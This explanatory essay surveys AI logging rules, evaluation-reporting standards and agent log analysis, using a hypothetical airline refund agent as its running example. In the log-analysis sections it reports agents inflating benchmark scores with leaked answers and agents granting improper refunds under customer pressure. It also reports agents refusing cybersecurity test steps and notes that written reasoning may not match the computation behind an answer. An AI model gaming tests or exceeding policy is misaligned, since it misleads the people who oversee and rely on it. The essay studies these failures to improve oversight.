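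The draft leaves so much open because, as its introduction points out, developers can't fully know what is worth logging until a system is running, and logging costs money and can slow the system down. But if an airline discovers after a complaint that it should have logged the agent's memory notes, it can start logging them only for later passengers.

### Describing a system's internals

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), better known as ISO/IEC 12792, is a finished standard that classifies the information a company might disclose about an AI system. Clause 8.6 covers access to internal elements such as source code, and Clause 9 covers the system's internal functioning "at the level of model components and algorithmic processes".

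The headings under clause 9 describe a design. They include the type of technology, the features the model extracts from its input, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, its *hyperparameters* (settings the developer chooses, such as the number of layers), the hardware and the computing cost. The refund agent's supplier could fill in every heading before the passenger wrote to the airline. The record would be the same for every customer, so it couldn't explain why one of them didn't get her refund.

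Clause 5.3 also describes the items as useful in at least some cases, and lets an organisation weigh the benefits and drawbacks of each. For example, releasing source code is not appropriate if it includes proprietary code, and a contract or privacy law can rule out other disclosures. This flexibility is reasonable for a vocabulary that has to fit every kind of AI system, but it means that a company can use the standard as intended and disclose very little about how its model works.

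The European telecommunications standards body ETSI goes further in one respect by asking for reasons. Its *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2023) defines *explicability* as the property of an action that people can account for or understand, and compares it to showing one's working in a maths exam. *Static* explicability is documentation that lets a layperson follow the system's purpose, data sources and main processing steps. *Run-time* explicability is a service inside the running system that collects evidence about a particular action and the data that contributed to it.

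The 2023 report was only advice. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Explicability and transparency of AI processing* (2025), a technical specification of the same name, updated it, turning several recommendations into requirements and adding a passage on logs. The documentation must now identify which events the system logs, and each record must contain enough information to identify what triggered the event. Each record should also give the time, the software versions, the hardware and the data involved, including where the data came from.

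That last item is better than anything in the AI Act's text, and it would help expose last year's policy page. However, the specification advises against recording every decision in detail, because a fast system could overload itself by doing so. Its stated goal is to ensure that "the rationale for a decision is clear". As with level 4 of IEEE 7001, the problem is that a language model has no written rule for a short record to name. A clear rationale would require a more detailed record, and even that might not be enough. ETSI mentions research methods for explaining models but does not require any of them.

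### Does any text require a record of what happens between the layers?

No. None of these texts requires anyone to record a model's activations.

CEN's definition of an event is literally broad enough to include a model's internal computation, but the draft's examples are things like sensor readings, processor load, accuracy and security status, and the logs record only events that meet criteria fixed in advance. A lawyer could still argue from the definition, because each layer changes the state of the system twice for every token. In a model with 50 layers, a 60-token reply involves 6,000 such changes, not counting those made while the model reads the text before it.

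Under the ISO/IEC logging draft, logs can include snapshots of "model state". The phrase appears next to memory usage and active components, so it probably refers to something like which model is loaded and whether it is running. The draft also lists "model execution" as a possible source of log data, but it doesn't require providers to use that source or to record model state.

Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) read the Act similarly. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* turns the Act into practical checks and sorts them by whether they examine the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. It places the check for tamper-evident records of a system's actions and decisions under processes.

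The omission is defensible. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* observes that the Act prescribes outcomes such as traceability and leaves the technical means to the provider. A legal requirement to record activations would make little sense for a system without layers, and might go out of date with the next type of model. It would also force companies to store huge quantities of numbers that few people can interpret.

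An investigator could often recompute a model's activations later by replay, which needs the exact input, the full reply and the model version. A law that doesn't require records of activations should at least require records of these three things.

None of these texts clearly requires a record of the full text that the model received. The ISO/IEC draft requires providers to log only the inputs and outputs relevant to detecting events, as often as is feasible and appropriate to the risk. *ComplianceAtlas* accepts a reference to the input, which is useless once the airline has deleted the conversation it points to. This gap is more serious than the lack of recorded activations, and much easier to fix.

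The provider may not hold the model either. If it rents the model from another company, it needs that company's help to replay a run. The AI Act requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply, but compliance doesn't involve activations, so the agreement needn't mention them.

Regulators have some power to ask for more information after the fact. Under the 2026 amendment, the EU's AI Office can order a company to explain its system and to retain any data needed to check compliance. This power applies mainly where the same company developed both the model and the system. It also cannot recover data that nobody kept.

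### A log entry for the refund agent

The following entry for the passenger's refusal is invented. It combines the fields from *ComplianceAtlas*, the ISO/IEC draft and ETSI's specification, so it contains more than Article 12 requires.

| Field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2028, 09:42:17 UTC | Very little |
| System and version | Refund agent 3.2 | Whether "3.2" also identifies the standing instructions and the model's weights |
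| Event | Outcome of user request: refund refused | Whether the refusal was correct |
| Input | Conversation 88140, message 3 | What she wrote, if the airline no longer has the conversation |
| Data used | Booking record, refund policy page | Which year's page it was, and whether it affected the reply |
| Output | "Your fare is not refundable." | Why the model produced it |
| Operator | Customer service, no staff member involved | Whether an employee could have stepped in |
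| Severity and risk flags | Routine, none | Whether anything went wrong, since nobody had noticed a problem |

This entry points to only one of the five possible causes of the refusal, the outdated page, and only if the airline labels its pages by year. The $300 instruction and the voucher note don't appear in it. A blocked payment would probably have its own entry, which an investigator would have to connect to this one. The entry would look the same if the cause was in the model's weights and activations.

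The right log entries are harder to find when several agents share a task. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that no single log then captures the complete decision. If one agent read the policy, a second checked for fraud and a third wrote to the passenger, each agent's log could be properly kept without recording the whole refusal.

### The human side of a decision

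Logs like this one also say little about the people involved. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, argues that many serious failures come from confusion between people and systems over who is doing what, and that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors misses this. It proposes recording six more things:

- when authority passes between a person and the system
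- what role the system was supposed to have, and what role it actually played
- the points at which a person could check its work
- attempts to correct a misunderstanding
- signs of whether the person and the system shared the same understanding
- who owned the final decision.

The paper applies its scheme to an invented hiring process and to the Air Canada refund case. In the latter, a record kept under the scheme might show that the airline described its agent as an assistant while letting it make final decisions, or that the passenger objected twice and never reached a human. Either fact could matter more to the passenger's lawyer than anything the model computed.

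The argument is less convincing as a reading of Article 12. The article requires logs to name the people who verify results only for remote biometric systems, which suggests that its drafters considered recording human involvement and chose not to require it elsewhere. The paper's better argument is the practical one that a deployer can hardly monitor how a system is working if the log omits what the deployer's own staff did. Its one invented case and one real case can illustrate this, but they can't show that investigators would reach better conclusions with the extra records.

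A security standard from outside EU law already calls for a little of this. *Agentic process evidence* reports that the *AI Security Verification Standard* from OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security, calls for audit logs of security-critical actions that an AI system takes on its own initiative. The logs must include who approved the action, when, with what parameters and with what result. This rule might cover an agent that paid out a large refund unprompted, but probably not one that refused a refund.

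## What must an evaluation report state so that an outsider can check it?

Before launch, the airline could judge the supplier's score of 94% on 200 refund requests only if the supplier's report explained how the test worked.

A guide from Canada's innovation ministry, ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, has a sensible list of the basics. It belongs to a series by members of the international network of government AI safety institutes. It tells evaluators to share as much as they safely can, in proportion to the risk, and at a minimum to state:

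- what the test is for, and which kinds of use the result applies to
- what the test measured and how, including the questions, the scoring rule and any instructions to the graders
- the exact version of the model or system, with its prompts and settings
- the uncertainty in the result and its other limits
- any ties between the evaluator and the developer.

For an agent, a reader also needs to know which tools it could use, how many attempts it had, and its token budget (the limit on how much text it could process or write during the test). Knowing what score would have led the supplier to postpone the launch also helps.

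### One score, two omissions

Suppose the supplier's report gives the 94% but omits two facts. The agent had five attempts at each request, and the supplier counted the request as handled if any attempt succeeded. The grader was another language model that read only the agent's replies.

A passenger gets one attempt. If the agent had the same chance $p$ of success on every attempt at every request, independently each time, then

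$$1-(1-p)^5 = 0.94, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.43$$

Because real requests differ in difficulty, the true single-attempt rate is higher than 43% and could be as high as 94%. Suppose the supplier's files show that the agent got 150 of the 200 requests right on its first attempt, or 75%. If the booking database then shows that in 24 of those 150 cases the agent reported a refund that was never issued, the number it got right falls to 126, or 63%.

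A confidence interval would not have exposed either omission. ISED wants almost every evaluation to report one, to show the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions. In its example, a model that scores 83 out of 100 has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. The supplier's interval would run from about 90% to 97%, which allows for chance in the choice of requests but not for extra attempts or a grader that accepts bad answers.

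Published scores have the same problem. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model LLaMA 65B scored both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same general-knowledge exam. The two testers used different harnesses, the software that runs a test and grades the answers. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, scores on supposedly identical tests can differ by as much as 20 points.

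Two scores can share a name but use different units. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is $e^{L/N}$, where $L$ is the total prediction error and $N$ is the length of the text. Some programs count the length in tokens and others in words. With the same total error for Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues got 5.47 using tokens and 8.79 using words. A reader who saw only the two numbers would think they came from different models, one much worse than the other.

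### STREAM's 28 criteria

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), gives a much more detailed checklist. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but McCaslin and colleagues expect much of it to apply to other subjects. They work mostly at research organisations that study or test advanced AI, including GovAI, METR and SecureBio, and they revised the checklist after comments from 23 experts in government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

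STREAM applies to the model report that a company publishes alongside a new model. Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth one point. The required information must be in the report itself, even if the benchmark's designers have published it elsewhere.

| Group | What the report must cover | Minimum, and what full credit adds (one example) |
|---|---|---|
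| Threat relevance (3 criteria) | The capability and threat in question; which scores would show that the model has or lacks the capability; a sample question and answer | A sample question; full credit adds whether it is typical |
| Test construction and grading (9) | Number of questions; answer format and scoring; who made the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they worked, how far they agreed. For a model as grader: which model, how it graded, whether anyone checked it | Whether anyone checked the automated grader; full credit adds a measure of agreement |
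| Elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance (3) | Exact model version; safeguards active during the test; prompts, tools and other methods | A list of methods; full credit adds detail, including time or token limits and sampling settings |
| Model performance (3) | Average or best score; uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions | An error range; full credit adds the number of runs |
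| Baseline (5) | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored, what time and resources they had. If not: why not, and what else to compare the score with | Number and qualifications of the people; full credit adds how the evaluators recruited them |
| Interpretation (5) | The conclusion about risk; what evidence would have changed it; likely near-term improvement; how long staff had to consider the results before release; notable disagreements | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion; full credit adds whether the evaluators registered this in advance |

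No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, since those about automated graders don't apply to a test with human graders. But McCaslin and colleagues consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny if it gets less than full credit on any criterion that applies.

The supplier would lose points for both omissions. The interpretation group would also have helped the airline, because the supplier would have had trouble explaining away 63% if it had written down beforehand that it would postpone the launch if the figure fell below 90%.

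A company can leave out hazardous details without losing points if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, which then vouches for them in the report. Companies can also black out parts of a sample question. One of the model answers in STREAM hides the pathogen, the gene and the laboratory steps, but readers can still see the kind of task and the answer's approximate length.

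### What three companies' reports contained

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares the checklist with the spring 2025 model reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. The count was at most 11 of 23 for any benchmark in the Claude report and at most 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. If we take the best treatment of each criterion from any of the reports, 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met, 8 of them fully. None of the reports met the other seven. No company gave a sample question, a full account of its elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would have changed its conclusion.

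Some of the gaps changed what a reader would conclude. OpenAI's report gave both o3 and the older o1 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting, which looks like no progress. That version of the test had one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, which requires a model to pick every correct choice, and o3 got 44% while o1 got 35%. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly level with them on the rest, though the experts had taken a harder version of one of them.

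All three researchers had helped to write STREAM, the checklist they were grading against, but they let the companies' safety teams dispute the grades before publication. The reports they chose were among the most detailed of their time, so the rest of the industry was probably doing worse. Because the reports came out before STREAM, the comparison can't show whether the checklist has changed anything.

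### Collecting everyone's scores in one place

STREAM is a way to judge one report at a time. Every Eval Ever is a common file format and public database for results from any source. In May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Each record has up to five blocks of information:

- **Source:** who ran the test, and whether they were the model's developer or an outsider.
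- **Model:** its name, and the service or software that ran it.
- **Settings:** for example the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.
- **Results:** the score, its scale, whether higher or lower is better, and any error range.
- **Individual answers (optional):** each prompt, output and score, and for agents the tool calls too, which amounts to attaching a behaviour log.

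Contributors can leave fields blank, and the record marks the gap instead of assuming a default. If two results conflict, the database keeps both.

Many fields in the results are blank. The results come in 31 formats, and on average across those formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, 23% the token limit and 27% the service that ran the model. Across all individual results, only 2% include the service.

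The optional block can reveal problems that average scores hide. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared individual answers with the official records. On one benchmark, the official run and the rerun had used different questions because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. On another, one model's official answers were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and a low score. Someone who saw only the averages might have concluded that the model had improved.

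*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents this database in a readable form, combining the results with descriptions of the benchmarks and facts about the models. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH can find out who reported the score, which version and portion of the benchmark it covers, and what scoring rule applied.

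Each card also shows whether the settings needed to repeat the test are given, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether the score is comparable with others. Researchers can see a list of the missing settings, while policymakers see a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

The gaps are enormous:

- 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For agents, the evaluation plan and limits were missing every time.
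- The median benchmark had 10.7% of the documentation that the cards look for.
- For 98.2% of the pairings of a model with a benchmark, only one party had reported a score.
- Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

On 180 pairings that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers stated none of the basic settings, while outsiders stated an average of 16.6% of them.

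A field may be blank even though the developer published the setting, for example in the appendix of a paper that nobody has transcribed. The figures therefore better reflect what a reader can readily find than what companies have disclosed. Even with every field filled in, a test may not be repeatable, because the check doesn't cover the hardware or the random seed (a number that fixes the random choices).

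### How open are the companies overall?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the latest edition of the index, scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its use after release, so evaluations are only a small part.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69 out of 100. IBM got 95, the highest score in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, with an average of 36. Some companies that release their models' weights still scored low, including DeepSeek with 32 and Alibaba with 26.

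Most of the companies publish many evaluation results, but often with too little detail for an outsider to reproduce them. A company earns the index's points for reproducibility only if it releases its code and prompts. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two averages aren't really comparable, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new, only 9 were unchanged, and many had become stricter. Particular cases are better evidence of a decline in transparency. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%.

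The index measures disclosure, not whether a model is safe or its tests are good. It also partly measures companies' effort, since they gained an average of 9.7 points by responding to their initial scores. A company can earn some points by explaining that a contract forbids it to disclose something. An airline choosing a supplier could use the index to see which developers tend to answer questions, but not to check the 94% figure.

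### Reasons for telling outsiders less

Publishing test questions can make a test unreliable, because later models may train on them and score well without being any better at the task. ISED therefore advises evaluators to keep some questions private and compare scores on the public and private portions, ideally with an impartial third party in charge of the private ones. Nobody has settled how much to hold back, because developers can generate practice questions from the ones they have seen. A report should still include a sample question, which reveals far less than the whole benchmark, and the number of attempts, which reveals nothing about the questions.

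Misuse is a more serious concern for some tests, because a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. ISED suggests giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as governments the sensitive details under controls, and the developer the detailed findings, including the weaknesses. The public then has to trust whoever saw the rest, and a company could call something dangerous when it is only embarrassing. The refund agent's supplier could reasonably withhold little beyond the phrasings that trick the agent into paying refunds nobody is owed.

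Companies also object to the work involved. One declined to take part in the transparency index because its team was too busy. For most of the items on these lists, though, the evaluator already has the information. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote their own sample answers, a few sentences were enough for many criteria. Every Eval Ever comes with software that automatically converts the logs of three common harnesses. Vague reports also impose costs on readers. IBM Research estimates that reproducing the results in the database would cost up to $370,000, excluding agents, reasoning models and repeated runs. The objection is fair for human baselines because experts are expensive, and STREAM accepts a reasoned explanation for not having one.

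The objection that checklists encourage box-ticking is harder to answer. An earlier version of the transparency index gave credit for describing a model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". Wan and colleagues responded by asking developers which specific capabilities they had trained the model to improve. STREAM also uses concrete questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. Evaluation Cards has no pass mark and displays what is missing.

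These measures make it harder for companies to give empty answers, but they don't improve the tests themselves. Under STREAM, a company that never checked its automated grader can get full credit for saying so and briefly explaining why. This is deliberate, because STREAM is designed to assess only the reporting, so that readers can judge the test.

### Almost nothing about internals

None of these schemes covers a model's activations. The most detailed record in Every Eval Ever goes only as far as prompts, outputs and tool calls, and STREAM's criteria on the model cover its version, its safeguards and how the evaluators ran it. Three of the transparency index's 100 indicators come closer: whether the developer describes the model's architecture in detail, whether it releases the weights, and whether users can see the text the model writes before its final answer.

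This is mostly fine for checking a score. The airline could discover, without looking inside the model, that the 94% was really 63%. It would need more to find out why the agent failed on particular requests, but a good report can help with that too. A supplier that filled in Every Eval Ever's optional block and identified the exact model version would have recorded most of what is needed to replay a request. If the weights were also public, an outsider could replay any request the agent got wrong.

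## What do logs of a system's behaviour show that its scores hide?

On a strict count, the supplier's agent got 74 of its 200 test requests wrong. It might have misread the refund policy 74 times, or the test's booking database might have been broken for an afternoon. The score would be 63% either way, so someone has to look at the behaviour logs to tell these cases apart.

### What a behaviour log contains

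*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a log as a record of inputs, a loop of actions, and outputs. These come from the benchmark, the model, and the *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and feeds the results back to it.

| Part | What it contains | Where it comes from | In one of the supplier's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
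| Inputs | The task, standing instructions, available tools, rules for stopping | The benchmark sets the task, the scaffold supplies tools and stopping rules, and the model's provider may add instructions | A customer's request, the refund policy, a booking-lookup tool |
| Loop | The model's text, including any visible reasoning; a tool call; the result or an error message | The model writes the text and the call, the scaffold runs the call, and the test environment returns the result | "Look up booking", then the booking record, then the next step |
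| Outputs | Why the run stopped, the final answer, the grade | The model or a limit ends the run, and the benchmark's grader marks it | "Your refund is on its way", marked correct |

The loop may run a few times or thousands of times. The inputs can be hard to reconstruct because they come from three places, and there may be no single party that has a copy of the whole text.

Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader saw, its marking instructions and its decision. In the supplier's case, such a log would have shown that the grader never saw the booking database.

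### Three ways a score can mislead

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of logs from well-known agent benchmarks, then compared what they found with reports from organisations that test advanced models. They sort the problems into three groups.

First, the score may not match the agent's ability (a failure of *internal validity*). In one cybersecurity test, agents found the answers in write-ups posted online, which inflated their scores. In another, researchers improved an agent's performance by 10% just by installing software packages that the standard setup lacked.

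An accurate measure of ability may still not carry over to real use (*external validity*). Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the code fixes that passed SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real software bugs. Another study found that agents kept getting better at cyberattacks as they were allowed more tokens, up to 50 million, so a test with a low token limit would underestimate what a patient attacker could do.

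A good score can also hide harm. In one test, web agents had to follow a policy document, and they broke the policy in nearly 40% of their successful runs. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged customers more than twice the correct amount. A score counts each such error as one failure, the same as asking for a booking number the customer had already given.

### A faulty airline test

The paper's main case study uses τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark from the company Sierra. It has 50 tasks in which an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database, makes changes and follows a written policy. Kirgis and colleagues examined logs from 13 agents that used the same simple scaffold but different models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

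The usual measure for this benchmark is *pass^5*, the chance that an agent succeeds at a task five times out of five. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks five times each, and succeeds 5, 5, 4 and 4 times. It has succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts, or 90%, but only two of the four tasks went right every time, so its pass^5 is 50%. If there are more than five attempts at a task, the measure is the share of all possible sets of five in which every attempt succeeded. For nine successes in ten attempts, that is

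$$\binom{9}{5}\Big/\binom{10}{5} = \frac{126}{252} = 50\%$$

The supplier's rule counted a task as passed if any of five attempts succeeded, whereas pass^5 requires all five to succeed. An agent with a 43% chance of success on every attempt would score 94% under the supplier's rule but about 1.5% on pass^5.

To find out whether the benchmark was treating the agents fairly, Kirgis and colleagues started with the tasks that almost every agent failed and those on which stronger agents did worse. Two language models then read logs of failed runs alongside the policy and the answer key, and people checked each task by hand. Half of the tasks, 25 of 50, turned out to be faulty:

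- In nine, the answer key conflicted with the policy. For example, it required the agent to cancel a booking that the policy did not allow it to cancel.
- In eight, the instructions to the simulated customer were ambiguous.
- In eight, the database or the grader was wrong. One grading error marked correct cancellations as failures.

Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half the test, raised the average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. The largest possible rise was to 41.6%, which would have happened if no agent had ever passed a faulty task. The agents therefore averaged only 1.6% on the faulty tasks, so those tasks measured almost nothing.

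The corrected score could still be too high, because the search covered only failures. The language models were instructed to stop as soon as they saw that a run had passed, so they could not find tasks that gave credit for a wrong answer. Exactly which tasks are faulty is also debatable, though the counts agree that about half are. A team at Amazon had independently flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were also on this list, and *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page on Princeton's dashboard of agent reliability, reports 24 with known issues.

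The second finding concerns customers who push for something the policy forbids, as the simulated customer does in 13 of the 25 sound tasks. A language model searched the logs for cases in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the older models, had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often, a difference that an airline choosing between them by score would have missed.

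I would put less weight on the exact ratio than on the fact that the two differ, since 13 tasks is a small sample.

Kirgis and colleagues publish accuracy figures for the language models used to look for faulty tasks, but not for the one used to look for persuasion.

### Reading logs that are too long to read

Few organisations could check their logs by hand. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 of the institute's logs, many of them dozens of pages long. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, could not review every log manually when it looked for cheating. Both used software, including language models that read and label the logs.

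The labels depend on a *rubric*, a written procedure for deciding whether a log shows a particular behaviour. For wrongly refused refunds, the airline's rubric might go like this:

1. If the customer did not ask for a refund, answer "no match" and stop.
2. Read the current refund policy, attached separately. If it does not entitle the customer to a refund, answer "no match" and stop.
3. If the agent issued the refund or passed the case to staff, answer "no match" and stop.
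4. Otherwise answer "match", and quote the lines that show it.

The attachment in step 2 is essential. Without it, the judging model would see only the log and would probably agree with the refusal even if the agent had retrieved last year's policy page.

Kirgis and colleagues offer four principles. Evaluators should first decide which of the three threats they are investigating, because that determines how much proof they need. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database, and the main danger is missing one. Evaluators should then check that the log contains everything the question requires, and test the rubric's labels against human labels, preferably on logs that were not used to write the rubric.

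The last principle is to compare the labels with outcomes. Suppose the agent wrongly refused 30 of 100 customers when the old policy page came up, and 5 of 100 when it didn't. The *risk ratio* is 6, which makes the page a likely cause of the wrong refusals, though only reruns could confirm it.

Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, give more practical instructions, with a worked example from a cybersecurity test:

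1. **Define the purpose.** The team wanted to know whether the test had worked as intended.
2. **Prepare the logs.** They put the logs in a database and removed incomplete runs.
3. **Explore.** They read some low-scoring runs and saw agents decline steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for words such as "sorry" missed many refusals, because models refuse in varied language.
4. **Refine the question.** It became whether refusals explained the failures.
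5. **Build a scanner,** meaning an automated check. A language model sorted each log into no refusal, partial, indirect or critical refusal. At first it sometimes carried on with the cybersecurity task instead of grading it, so they rewrote its instructions.
6. **Validate.** They compared its labels with human labels on 400 samples.
7. **Use the results.** They counted refusals for each model, and could rerun the affected tasks.

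In validation, the scanner scored 0.998 out of 1 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed refusals and false alarms, and chose the correct label out of four 99.0% of the time. But refusals are fairly easy to recognise, and the human labels came from the researcher rather than independent raters. The team also used the validation results to rewrite the definition of an indirect refusal, then checked the revised definition against the same samples, which is a weaker test than using new ones.

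Judging models do worse on harder questions. In the τ-Bench study, GPT-5 caught 23 of the 25 faulty tasks but wrongly flagged 12 sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 24 and wrongly flagged 9. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three judging models with human labels on 200 samples and found strong agreement on narrow checks, such as which files an agent had read. The models struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, because they had to track every action in a long log.

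Agreement between judges is only limited evidence that they are right. The two judges in *BAITBENCH* (2026) agreed on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 cases chosen for their difficulty. *BabelJudge* (2026) reports that judges can also favour longer logs regardless of whether the extra steps helped, or overlook a wrong value in a tool call. A judge that overlooks wrong values could miss a refund of $3,000 that should have been $300.

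Dubois and colleagues recommend that evaluators split long logs into pieces, require the judging model to quote the passage it relies on, and repeat the validation whenever they change that model. How many human labels are enough is still an open question.

### Tools, and formats that only partly fit together

Inspect, the UK institute's open-source software for running evaluations, automatically writes a log for every test. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, each log records the model and its settings, errors, token use, and each task's input, output, expected answer and score. It also records later edits to the log's tags and metadata. Some log files are several gigabytes in size.

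By default, Inspect keeps the raw requests and responses only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that failed. The log still contains the conversation, but the raw request is the best evidence of exactly what the evaluator sent. The option to keep every raw request and response is worth turning on for any run that someone might want to replay.

Two popular tools for analysing logs are Inspect Scout, which Dubois and colleagues use, and Docent, which Kirgis and colleagues use. Docent lets an evaluator apply a rubric to each log and then group the results, for example by cause of failure. Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, part of Docent's documentation, warns against leading questions. A language model asked how two logs differ is likely to come up with a difference even if there isn't one.

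Scout and Docent both read Inspect's logs. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* lists several other sources that Scout can read, and users can write converters for other formats. Docent also reads the Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), a shared format from the testing framework Harbor. According to Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, each step can contain a message, written reasoning, tool calls, their results and usage figures. ATIF has no field for activations, but it has optional fields for the model's exact input and output tokens, which are the data needed for replay.

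Log formats are still only partly compatible. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Semantics*, collected 64,380 runs on SWE-bench from agents built on 43 frameworks. They found no common format and needed 45 separate programs to read the logs. Converting logs can also lose information. Harbor may leave out system messages when it loads an ATIF log into a different agent, according to its *Loading trajectories*. Developers normally put standing instructions in those messages, so the airline's $300 rule could be lost. Some agents produce only plain text, so the converter described in *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) has to infer the structure of their logs.

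Even in a common format, logs would not have the same meaning for every system. Ma and colleagues found that runs with fewer errors were more likely to succeed for 47 combinations of model and framework, and less likely to succeed for 48. An agent designed to edit code, test it and try again may produce many errors because it keeps trying, while for another agent a series of errors means that it is stuck. An auditor who learned to spot trouble in one supplier's logs could easily misread another's.

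### Is log analysis worth the trouble?

Several of the researchers behind the Kirgis paper work for organisations that make log-analysis tools, so the objections deserve fair consideration. The paper answers three of them.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that better benchmarks wouldn't make log analysis unnecessary, because designers can't foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find. The history of τ-Bench supports them. Sierra has corrected tasks in the airline test and two others, but its *𝜏³-Bench* credits many of the fixes to outside audits. Even a perfect benchmark wouldn't have prevented a problem reported on Princeton's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*. The leaderboard's maintainers withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's scaffold included tasks from the test.

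A test is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and a shortcut that works in the test may not work there. This is a convincing reply to the objection that only outcomes matter, however the agent achieves them. It is less convincing when the concern is that customers could persuade an agent to give improper refunds. An airline could measure that without reading logs, by testing the agent on pushy customers and checking the database for such refunds. But it would first have to think of the problem, and reading logs is a good way to discover which outcomes to test.

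The most serious objection to using a model to judge logs is that it has the same faults as the agent it judges and is expensive to run on million-token logs. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that a judge reads each log only a few times. The evidence supports them on narrow questions. On broader ones, the results depend heavily on human checks. If Kirgis and colleagues had trusted GPT-5 alone, they would have thrown out 35 tasks instead of 25. Using a model is therefore cheaper than having people read every log, but the budget has to include time for human checks.

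Kirgis and colleagues want companies to release logs with new models by default, restricting access where privacy or trade secrets require it. Even the logs of the 74 failed requests would be more useful to an airline buying an agent than a more precise score.

### Two identical logs, two different computations

Suppose the airline tries agents from two suppliers. Each receives the passenger's message, looks up the same booking, reads the same policy page and replies, "Your fare is not refundable." Their logs are identical, but one model may have refused because of the fare code and the other because of the passenger's angry tone. The airline could send both agents a politer version of her message and see whether either changes its answer, but that only tests explanations somebody has thought of.

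The same thing can happen with a single supplier if it updates the model's weights but keeps the label "Refund agent 3.2". Two runs with identical logs may then have involved different computations. A log that identifies the exact weights and every token avoids this problem because it makes replay possible, but it still doesn't show which parts of the input influenced the answer. The model's written reasoning may fill that gap, but only if it reflects what actually drove the answer.

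## Is a model's written reasoning a record of how it reached its answer?

A model's written reasoning, which developers call its chain of thought, is only a partial record of how the model reached its answer, and it is least reliable for short decisions like refusing a refund. It can run to thousands of words. In the refund agent's log it might read, "Basic fare. Basic fares are non-refundable under section 4. Decline politely." This gives a reason in plain English, so it looks like the log entry the investigator has been missing.

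Researchers often treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how it reached its answer. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025), which argues against this, found that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed presented written reasoning as a way to make models interpretable. The share was higher among papers on autonomous systems (17 of 27) and medicine (16 of 42).

### Why the text can differ from the computation

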